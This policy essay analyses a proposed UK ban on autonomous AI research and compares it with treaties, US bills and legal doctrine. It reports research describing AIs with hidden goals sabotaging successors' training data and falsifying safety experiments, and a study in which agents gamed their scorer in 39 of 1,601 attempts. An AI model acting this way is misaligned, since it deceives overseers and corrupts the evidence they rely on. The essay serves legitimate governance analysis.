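Because the list is open, a court can already apply the ban to an unlisted research task. Ministers can go further by adding new accelerants, which need not involve automation. If a minister decided that methods for training AI on scattered, ordinary computers would make superintelligence significantly more feasible, the minister could name those methods in regulations. People who developed them by hand would then face life imprisonment.

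ControlAI apparently meant to require a vote in Parliament before each accelerant is added, but the subsection imposing that requirement mistakenly refers to itself instead of the power to add accelerants. Under the literal wording, additions would follow the draft's default procedure, in which regulations become law unless Parliament rejects them. A court might correct the mistake, but Parliament should fix it first because using the power creates crimes punishable by life imprisonment.

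### From a red line to a crime

The idea of requiring human approval for AI self-improvement is older than the bill. Chinese and Western scientists adopted it in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes it as one of five red lines. The other four concern seeking power, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and deceiving the system's designers or regulators.

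The scientists' line on self-improvement, mentioned earlier as an example of a capability rule, requires "explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers the creation of new systems of "similar or greater abilities". A large model that trained a much weaker one would therefore not cross the line, although it could breach the UK draft. But the line requires people to help with the work as well as approve it, while ControlAI requires only prior specification or approval.

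The statement has no definition of approval. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, wrote that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, government policy and civil society. It recommends four safeguards instead of a ban:

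1. Developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they consider them safe, even when AI does much of this work.
2. They should be able to detect AI agents seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting a training run without permission.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research.
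4. They should secure critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

The paper calls for the safeguards on understanding and misuse to be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. It defines that point as when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The safeguards on disclosure and security can wait a little longer, until agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used at the frontier. The paper says this might never happen.

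Clymer and colleagues assumed that competition would push companies to hand research over to AI, and asked how they could do it more safely. Their safeguards impose duties on automated research but forbid no tasks and set no penalties. ControlAI's draft responds to the same worry but forbids autonomous AI research outright. Many people who accept the Beijing red line might still prefer Clymer and colleagues' 2025 safeguards to a criminal offence.

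### Restricted research in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction, have written a treaty with another kind of research ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine checks on compliance. It lists:

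- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed
- training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that avoid the treaty's limits on computing power
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities.

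A Research Controls division, with a representative from each country, would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which governments would have to monitor but not ban, or "prohibited". Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so a university lecture could break the rules.

The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change them, but each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could move the boundaries of restricted research at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than passing a statute, but it also means a lawful project could become unlawful overnight without a vote in any legislature.

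Article IV would also limit anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations, roughly what 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a week, to an approved list of methods. New methods would be forbidden at that scale until approved, so the drafters would not have to think of each dangerous one in advance. But researchers would need permission for harmless improvements too.

The treaty and ControlAI's UK draft would prohibit quite different work. If a British scientist invented a far more efficient training method with pencil and paper, the treaty would restrict her work, but the UK draft would not, because no AI did the research. An autonomous agent that spent a month improving a model for reading X-rays could breach the UK draft, but the treaty would allow this research if it did not advance general abilities.

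MIRI would prohibit broad categories of research because it aims to stop AI capabilities from advancing at all. Limits on training runs become much less useful if anyone discovers how to build a dangerous model with less computing power. MIRI admits that prohibiting this research is difficult when the knowledge is already spread across private companies. ControlAI addresses a smaller part of the problem, although it defines the systems involved broadly.

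### Khanna's bill and the Sanders–Casar wording

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September 2026 and gave CNBC a summary. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, described the bill from CNBC's report without having seen it.

According to Stan, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

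These descriptions leave it unclear what would be banned. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* refers to AI "capable of" improving itself without human input. A ban on models with that ability would be a capability rule, whereas a ban on models that actually improve themselves would be closer to a named-task rule. A laboratory that used a capable model only for customer service would violate the first ban but not the second.

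Khanna had discussed such a ban on television the day before, while calling for an American treaty with China and supporting the bill from Sanders and Casar. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, he defined self-improving AI as "AI that can train itself" and said that "we don't have the capability to do" it now. By his account, a ban would not stop anything companies currently do.

ControlAI's list would take effect much sooner than Khanna's ban because it doesn't require an AI to train itself or complete a whole cycle of improvement. A model that redesigns another model's reward without approval could be enough, and today's models can already do such work. Khanna's statement makes his own ban sound like a small burden, but it can't be used to reassure engineers about ControlAI's.

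Sanders and Casar target automated research as a capability. Casar said their bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate. This is his description, and a court would look to the statutory text. But under a rule worded this way, a developer whose model had that capacity could not comply by keeping people in charge. Under ControlAI's list, the same model would be lawful as long as people approved each material stage of its research.

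The British list covers a weak agent that redesigns rewards badly and without approval, even if it could never develop a useful AI system on its own. Casar's wording would not cover it. The American sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, while the UK draft proposes life imprisonment and turnover-based fines.

### Why name the tasks?

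MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit AI training according to what the finished system can do. They base the limits on computing power instead because, as Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A task ban avoids this problem because an inspector can look into who designed a reward as early as the first week of a project, long before there is a model to test.

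A ban on named tasks still requires some forecasting, because someone has to judge whether a kind of research makes superintelligence significantly more likely. But Parliament would make that judgment once, when it approved the law, so officials would not have to repeat it for every model. If the judgment were wrong, the law would forbid a great deal of harmless research.

Acting early is more valuable if progress could speed up suddenly. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate AI research, a feedback loop might produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. A regulator who waited for a finished model before acting could be one or two generations behind. If progress stayed slow, regulators would have more time to test each model and less need for a task ban.

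A ban on named tasks can also protect the evidence that other safety rules depend on. Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI with hidden goals might plant those goals in its successor's training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour. A capability rule would then rely on tests that the AI had corrupted. Such sabotage would be harder if people chose the data, rewards and tests and understood what they were approving.

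Engineers benefit from concrete instructions too. "Do not let the agent change the reward until someone has approved the change" can go on a checklist. It is much harder to give staff an instruction based on whether the finished system could defeat the armed forces. The phrases "substantial extent" and "material stage" make ControlAI's list somewhat less clear, but a minister or regulator could explain them with examples.

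### Does the ban criminalise ordinary engineering?

The main objection to ControlAI's list is that it describes everyday work. Companies already use models to write training code, generate practice problems and grade other models' answers. Because the list includes evaluation methods, it could also cover an agent that invents new ways to catch another model lying.

Much AI-assisted programming would remain lawful. A programmer who decides what to build and has a model write the code has specified the objectives and methods herself. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, but proving a breach would also require evidence about who made the decisions. The main problem is work in which people set a goal and let a program find a way to reach it, which is common and often useful in engineering.

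Sobel addressed the broader worry about industry in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He argued that Britain deserves growth but cannot safely use AI to get it without regulating the most advanced systems, and that a law should redirect companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. Pinsent Masons reported that when he introduced the bill, he told Parliament that AI promised great benefits for science, medicine and prosperity, but that superintelligence "would not be a tool".

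This is a good answer to the charge that the sponsors oppose AI in general, but a weaker one to an engineer who fears prosecution, because section 6 is not limited to the most advanced systems. Prosecutors might decline to charge a student who let one small model tune another, but the draft does not require the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent before a case begins. The treaty follows Sobel's distinction more closely, since it restricts improvements to general-purpose training and exempts work on particular applications that does not raise general abilities.

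The draft is also much more lenient towards developers who ignore the required precautions on dangerous skills. They face only a fine, they have a defence of reasonable excuse, and the burdens on them must be proportionate to risk. Section 14 has no such defence or proportionality requirement. A small company that let an agent redesign its spam filter could therefore face a heavier maximum penalty under section 14 than a large company would face under section 13 for ignoring the rules on hacking skills. The large company might also be guilty of recklessness under the main ban, but prosecutors would have to prove more.

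ControlAI could fix this and keep the list. It could limit section 14 to general-purpose models above a certain size, define what counts as a material stage, and reserve prison for people who knowingly let an AI direct research on the most capable systems. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has refused to support the full ban but is considering narrower measures against national-security risks. A limited offence would be more likely to qualify as one of those measures.

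## What exceptions do these rules allow?

ControlAI could soften its ban on automated research by covering fewer systems, or by keeping the ban broad and adding exceptions. Exceptions in AI rules usually depend on who is acting, their purpose, how far development has got, or whether someone has given permission.

| Basis | Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education "for medical or safety reasons" |
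| Actor | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) | Live identification of people in public by the police, where "strictly necessary" for listed aims |
| Stage | EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service" |
| Permission | UK draft, section 6(3) | AI research with aims and methods "specified or approved by a natural person" before each material stage |

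A purpose exception depends on how people describe what they are doing. An employer might say it monitors staff for stress to keep them safe. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 reject this argument, so a system for spotting burnout or depression at work remains illegal. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act also has purpose exceptions, including one for sharing an intimate image in good faith for medical treatment.

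The AI Act's exception for police is narrower than the table suggests, because it also depends on purpose and permission. Police may use live identification to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the application is rejected they must stop and delete the data.

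The early-stage exception doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate clause exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. These exclusions suit a law about products, but Hernandez warned in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that an AGI ban drafted the same way would fail. A ban on automated research that exempted all research before release would prohibit almost nothing.

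### Defences in the UK draft

The UK draft has no exception for a good purpose. Under section 7(3), people accused of intentionally developing superintelligence, or helping to, cannot defend themselves by showing that the work was meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Section 14, which creates a separate offence of automated research, doesn't repeat this list, but British criminal law has no general defence of good motives.

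The UK draft makes no exception for the state either. The parts containing the main offences bind the Crown, so the armed forces and the government's AI Security Institute would have to obey the same rules as a private laboratory. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The draft's one large exception is prior human approval. This exception is part of the definition of automated research, so a prosecutor would normally have to prove that nobody gave approval. Anyone can approve the work, including a junior employee of the company doing it. The draft has no licensing scheme, so laboratories would in effect license themselves, and some might do so carelessly. Khanna's bill would reportedly give a new federal agency the power to approve or refuse the work.

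Human approval also does not exempt work on the four precursor skills. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, to see whether their tests can detect it. If they deliberately made a model better at manipulating people into harmful acts, they would breach section 7 of the UK draft even if a person had approved every step.

In a case of recklessness, a court would have to consider any extra precautions the accused had taken. But section 8(4) excludes precautions designed to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. A laboratory therefore could not cite its work on containing or controlling such a system, however good that work was.

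Only individuals can use section 22's defence of innocent involvement, so a company deceived by one of its own teams would have to argue that it lacked the required intention. Failing to obey an inspector or an emergency order is an offence only if done "without reasonable excuse", but the bans on superintelligence and automated research do not include that phrase.

Two further sections protect people who come forward:

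- **Self-reporting (section 23):** ministers must create a scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from reporting accidents. Anyone using it must show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. People who help to expose somebody else's offence can also have their own liability reduced, if they do so before they come under investigation.
- **Whistleblowing (section 24):** ministers must set up secure, anonymous channels, and grant immunity to people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

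Both sections have drafting problems. The Act would take effect three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to create the schemes, so for up to three months an engineer could face a life sentence without either protection. The immunity for whistleblowers covers only prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, while the bans on superintelligence and automated research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the draft would protect an engineer from charges such as concealing information but not from those that carry life imprisonment.

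### What the MIRI treaty permits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using existing AI services, as long as large groups of chips were monitored. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without asking permission. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing. The treaty would forbid larger runs, and it would also forbid using more than 10²³ operations to further train an older model.

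The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general considered safe. Exempted work could exceed the 10²⁴ limit, although the United States or China could veto the exceptions. A safety evaluation tests a model, so the phrase doesn't clearly cover training a model to be more honest.

There is no general exception for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Such an exception is less necessary in the treaty than in the UK draft, because the treaty's restrictions on research would usually not cover a study of why models lie.

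MIRI's plan depends on alignment research succeeding, because one suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that the field has reliably solved alignment problems for years. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI could do this research fast enough for a short pause to be enough, and they write that relying on it to do so would be "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and building stronger ones would add to the danger. Developers would also need good grounds to believe that the systems doing the research shared their goals or were safely under control.

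### What a ban without a safety exception would give up

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that tried to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery of users, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an interest in its success.

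Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

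(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The study combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by working only on the easiest test. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

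For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

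Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported as its best. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might have cheated more successfully.

One experiment came close to what supporters of a named-task ban fear. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

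Section 14 would probably forbid this research in Britain. The agents chose the methods and data, and the reviewer that approved their code before each training run was another copy of Claude, not a "natural person". A laboratory could comply by having somebody read each agent's paper before training began. At ten minutes per paper, 1,601 papers would take about 267 hours and cost about $40,000 at the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers. A large AI company could easily afford that, but many university groups could not.

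The study gives good evidence for exempting work on faults that researchers know how to measure. It provides much less evidence about alignment problems that have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers could then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't, even if no AI had deliberately sabotaged the work. An exception that covered all automated alignment research might therefore produce false assurance along with useful results.

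People could continue safety research under a ban, and might benefit from the slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with each generation of models before the next arrives. A ban that slowed development would give them more time, even if it also took away their AI assistants.

Time alone would not make AI safe, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. If the laboratory pauses capability work and gives all its computing power to customers, the models already in use remain dangerous and safety knowledge doesn't grow. In the paper's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the monthly risk limit allows,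 so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction at least 17.2 months.

These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. They still show why the exception could matter more the longer a ban lasts.

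### How safety research can make AI more capable

The main argument against the exception is that safety research often also improves capabilities. In a 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human judgments of the models' answers, to make them follow users' intentions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same approach later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

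Several of the faults that Chen and colleagues studied also make a model less useful as a product. A model that stops inventing facts is safer, but customers will also trust it with more work. A model that stops exploiting loopholes in its instructions can be left alone with longer programming tasks. A company could honestly describe fixing these faults as safety research and end up with a much more capable system.

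The research method is even easier to reuse. The agents proposed ways to train a model, measured the results with tests of honesty and tried again. If a company replaced those tests with tests of programming or chip design, the same agents would be doing the research that ControlAI wants to ban. They might even do it better than the honesty research, since Chen and colleagues expect capabilities to improve faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

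In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, one model wrote data to train a more capable one, without a person directing each step. The purpose was safety, but a company allowed to do this would also gain experience in automating the training of successor models. If the exception covered all such work, much of what the ban was meant to prevent could continue, labelled as safety research.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of a different danger from safety methods, that people could deliberately misuse techniques for controlling what a model will say. It still opposes halting alignment research, because badly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides and the potential harm grows as AI acts with less supervision. Similarly, the objection to an unlimited exception does not justify refusing every exception.

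### Ways to narrow the exception

A regulator could approve individual projects. The MIRI treaty would take a similar approach to safety evaluations, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed some otherwise forbidden activities if a joint commission approved them. For automated safety research, the regulator could approve a plan that listed the models the AI agents could train, the faults they would work on and the tests they could use to judge success. The agents could then run many experiments without a person approving each one.

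The plan could also limit side effects by requiring approved projects to reject methods that make a model significantly more capable, just as Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly less capable. This would address the dual-use problem directly, but only for the abilities that someone tested. The study's checks on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions would not have revealed that a model had become better at hacking. A company could also later use a method developed in an approved project for something else.

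Limits on computing power would be easier to express as a number but less effective at restricting small experiments. A chip of the kind the study used can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so half an hour of training uses at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than 1/5,000 of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI treaty, and even 1,601 such runs combined would fall below that level. A limit could keep agents from working on the largest models, but it would not stop them from discovering methods in small experiments that work on larger models too.

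A limit also requires someone to decide which computing counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project has suggested that at least 70% of a company's computing go to customers and at least 25% to published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. As Gan notes, a regulator would have to see how the company classified its computing. The same chips can do all three jobs, and Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A company that wanted to do more capability research could relabel some of it as safety research.

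A duty to publish would make relabelling harder, because outside researchers could see what the company had done, and it would let other developers fix the same faults. But publishing a method that improves capabilities would give it to every competitor, including those in countries without a ban. The MIRI treaty instead has governments make "controlled" research available to its technical body for review. A national law could do the same and have the regulator release only the findings safe to share. The short papers that the agents wrote before each experiment would be useful here, because the study fixed their text before anyone knew the results, and a second program checked that they matched the code.

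An expiry date would stop an exception from outlasting the conditions that justified it. A project that was reasonable with Claude Opus 4.8 might be reckless with a model that could hide its cheating. Emergency orders in the UK draft last six months, and a minister who renews one must explain why to Parliament. Permission for safety research could also last six months, with renewal depending on what the project had found and whether its agents had stayed within the plan. The MIRI treaty's general reviews, planned for every three years, would be far too infrequent for this purpose.

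A regulator can end a project when its permission expires but cannot undo what the company has learned, and the other conditions share this weakness. The initial decision to approve a project therefore matters most. Approval would be easiest to defend for work on small models and measurable faults, with reports to the regulator and permission that expires within months. An exception that let an AI train the next frontier model would need a much stronger case, even if everyone involved wanted to make that model safer.

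## What do lists of banned tasks fail to cover?

Besides the work it deliberately exempts, a list of banned tasks can miss work that its drafters did not foresee or that a laboratory has arranged to fall outside its wording. Both can happen under section 6 of ControlAI's draft, which requires a prosecutor to show that a company aimed to have AI carry out AI research to a substantial extent, and that the AI would act with material autonomy. The table applies these conditions to seven practices that speed up AI development.

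| Practice | Is it AI research under section 6? | Does the AI have material autonomy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI completes code as an engineer types | Yes | No, the engineer decides what the code does | Lawful |
| An AI runs a parameter search that a person designed | Yes | Probably not, since a person fixed the method and the ranges | Probably lawful |
| An AI proposes 200 designs and a person approves them all with one click | Yes | Not on a literal reading, since a person approved them first | Probably lawful |
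| An AI writes training data | Yes | Only if nobody specified or approved the method | Depends on who chose the method |
| An AI makes general software tools that also speed up research | Probably not | Often | Probably lawful |
| People train a larger model with more computing power | Yes, but people do it | No | Lawful under section 6 |
| An AI does banned research abroad | Yes | Yes | Lawful if no substantial part takes place in Britain |

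Code completion is the easiest case. The program may suggest a training method the engineer had not considered, but she reads and accepts the suggestion before training starts. The answer could change if she handed over the whole project, because the system would then be likely to choose methods as well as write code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems.

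The parameter search is the tuning program from an earlier example. The engineer decided how and where it searches and what counts as success, so she is better described as having specified the method in advance.

A search that changes programs as well as numbers would be harder to defend. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes AI tools that write an algorithm, test it and rewrite it, while people choose the problem and the goal. One of them, OpenEvolve, found a better algorithm than any previously known for balancing a model's work across many chips. No person specified that design, and it makes AI systems run better. A laboratory could therefore go from lawful to criminal conduct by extending the same kind of search from numbers to programs.

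### Approval without scrutiny

Bulk approval is the simplest way around the draft. Section 5(4) discounts human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" or that falls short of "meaningful human direction or control" over the important steps, but the autonomy test in section 6 contains neither limit.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes to a training method. Reviewing each for one minute would take a supervisor more than three hours, so she reads a one-page summary and approves them all. If the agent wrote the summary, she is relying on the system she is supposed to direct. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to avoid using AI to assess safety evidence unless they had compelling reasons to trust it. Section 6 requires only that a "natural person" specify or approve the work.

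A laboratory could ask a person to approve a process instead of individual designs. The instruction "Try any change that lowers the error rate" is arguably a method that a person has approved. A court might reply that such a broad instruction leaves the real designs to the AI. It would then have to decide how specific an instruction must be, and the draft gives no guidance on that.

### Progress without a forbidden step

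Training data raises a similar problem even when human approval is careful. A model that writes 200,000 maths problems is following a researcher's method if she specifies the subjects, the format and how to check the answers. But the laboratory is probably breaking the law if the model chooses what its successor should learn.

Clymer and colleagues describe a process they call recursive learning, in which a model writes training data, learns from it, becomes better at writing training data and repeats the cycle. This differs from an AI inventing better algorithms because the method can stay the same throughout. A person could study the whole cycle, approve it once and let it run for months. The draft requires approval before each material stage of "direction or design", but after that first approval there might be no new design to approve. Clymer and colleagues are very uncertain whether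 such a cycle would produce rapid improvement, but if it did, the ban could fail to cover one of the processes that most worry its supporters.

General software tools speed up research more indirectly. An agent might make every experiment faster by improving a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. The draft's last group of tasks covers hardware and computing infrastructure "primarily intended" for AI, but banks and games studios use compilers too. The prosecution would have a better case if the laboratory commissioned a compiler only for its own training runs.

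People can also make AI more capable without any help from AI, for example by training an old design on ten times as many chips. The draft would require ministers to list computing power as a "precursor resource" and designated suppliers to record who uses it, but it sets no limit on how much anyone may use. A team that scaled up an old design could still breach section 7, the main ban, if it intended the larger model to be materially better at hacking or another precursor skill.

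The American bill from Sanders and Casar would cover this kind of progress. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would stop anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The pause would apply regardless of who designed the training, but an agent that freely redesigned small models below the threshold would not trigger it.

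Much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic might have been lawful under section 6, since METR found that human researchers remained in control. If those researchers chose the experiments and approved the methods, the task list would have allowed them to keep doing so.

### Work done abroad

A company could avoid the ban by moving the research out of Britain. Under section 38, it commits an offence only if a substantial part of the "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place in Britain. Renting foreign chips would not avoid the ban if staff in London still ran the project. A London board that approved an overseas laboratory's budget twice a year would probably not break the law, although a court could consider funding decisions when judging how much control the board had.

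The company could then bring the results back to Britain. The draft prohibits operating a superintelligence there, but it has no separate offence of using a weaker model that autonomous agents improved abroad. A British laboratory could buy such a model and, with proper human approval, use it for its own research. ControlAI does not claim that a national ban would be enough, and its draft would require the government to seek an international agreement that also restricts accelerants.

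### Relabelling and dividing research

Companies could also use the wording about purpose to avoid the ban. The data group covers material that an AI acquires or generates "for the purpose of improving AI systems". Suppose a company's agents write detailed solutions for paying customers, and a year later a manager decides to train the next model on them. The agents wrote the solutions to serve customers, and a person made the later decision. The company has obtained the same data, but no AI generated it for the purpose of training.

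A company can also divide a project among several agents. One agent lists promising ideas, an employee forwards the list to a second agent that designs experiments, and another employee forwards the designs to a third that runs them. If forwarding counts as approval, a human has approved every stage. The company could also spread the agents over many teams and argue that AI does no substantial part of any team's research.

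Section 22, which makes participants in an offence liable too, would help against some of these schemes, but only if a prosecutor can show that at least one individual or company did everything section 14 requires for an offence.

### Methods that do not exist yet

Drafters also have to describe future research in today's terms. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that "overspecification can prove a trap" when technology changes. The EU had written its rules for general-purpose AI around "models", but systems and agents built from models may already have been replacing the models themselves as a source of risk. Compute thresholds were also based on the assumption that scaling up pre-training would remain the main way to make AI more capable, while companies were already turning to models that spend longer reasoning.

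Companies still use pre-training. Anthropic plans to start its next run in January, after a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Caputo's warning still matters, because a rule can become less useful even if the method it covers only loses some of its importance.

ControlAI's list should stay useful longer than a list of particular algorithms, because "modify reward mechanisms" describes a function and would apply to a reward system nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that it assumes development happens in distinct stages. Today a laboratory designs an experiment, runs it and looks at the results, so a person has an obvious moment to intervene. A future model might learn continuously from its work, changing its own methods a little with each task. A judge would then have trouble identifying when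 somebody should have given approval.

### How courts read lists

One presumption judges use to decide what a list includes is that naming some things excludes others, which lawyers call *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*. If a park notice says "dogs and cats must be on a lead", a visitor may reasonably conclude that the rule does not apply to a tortoise. The presumption is only a guide. In *Colquhoun v Brooks* (1888), an English judge called it a valuable servant but a dangerous master, since a drafter may leave something out by accident.

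It matters less for an open list such as ControlAI's. But judges also read words in the context of the words around them, and they interpret a general phrase after a list as covering only things of the same kind. In *Powell v Kempton Park Racecourse* (1899), a statute against betting in a "house, office, room, or other place" did not apply to an open-air enclosure at a racecourse. Section 6 puts its general words before its list, so this rule does not apply directly. A defendant could still argue that the section does not cover an ordinary compiler, because all six groups concern AI systems or the equipment for them.

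Courts are more cautious when a breach is a crime, because people should be able to find out what is illegal before they act, and because legislators rather than judges should decide what deserves punishment. The European Convention on Human Rights also bars courts from extending an offence by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage.

A list written for older technology can fail to cover newer technology even if it ends with a catch-all phrase, as the American case *McBoyle v United States* (1931) shows. A federal law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. It listed cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown to another state. An aeroplane literally fits the closing phrase, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because it thought the wording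 would make people think only of vehicles that move on land. Congress did not add aircraft until 1945.

In the English case *Fisher v Bell* (1960), a shopkeeper had displayed a flick knife in his window with a price. The statute made it an offence to sell such a knife or offer it for sale, but in contract law a display only invites customers to make an offer. The court acquitted him, noting that the statute, unlike some others, did not expressly cover goods "exposed" for sale. Parliament closed the gap the following year. A laboratory accused of careless approvals could make the same argument about section 6. Its argument would be stronger, because the words about perfunctory involvement that section 6 lacks appear in the section immediately before it.

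The prosecution would have arguments too, because British judges look at a statute's purpose and use the narrow reading mainly when real doubt remains. In *Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords considered a law that defined a human embryo by reference to fertilisation. Scientists had since found a way to create embryos without it. The judges held that the law still applied, because Parliament had meant to regulate embryos made outside the body and could not have intended to leave out the new kind. However, the case was about a regulator's powers, and nobody faced prison.

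A court might also have to repair the definition of autonomy. Section 6(3) defines it "for the purposes of subsection (3)", so the definition refers to itself, while the phrase that needs defining is in subsection (2). Somebody probably merged two subsections and forgot to renumber the rest. Judges can correct obvious mistakes, as the House of Lords did in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but Lord Nicholls said in that case that judges may need to read a law that imposes punishment more strictly. Parliament could avoid the argument by correcting the subsection numbers.

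### How much would a partial ban slow research?

A list with gaps could still be worth having if people kept control of enough of the work. A formula for parallel computing, Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work that people do with AI. If a share *f* of research time must stay human, and the rest runs *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

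1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

Suppose AI could do every research task ten times as fast as people. If a ban reserved a fifth of the work for people, research that takes people 100 days would take 20 days of human work and 8 days of AI work. That is 28 days in all, a speed-up of about 3.6 times, compared with ten times without the ban.

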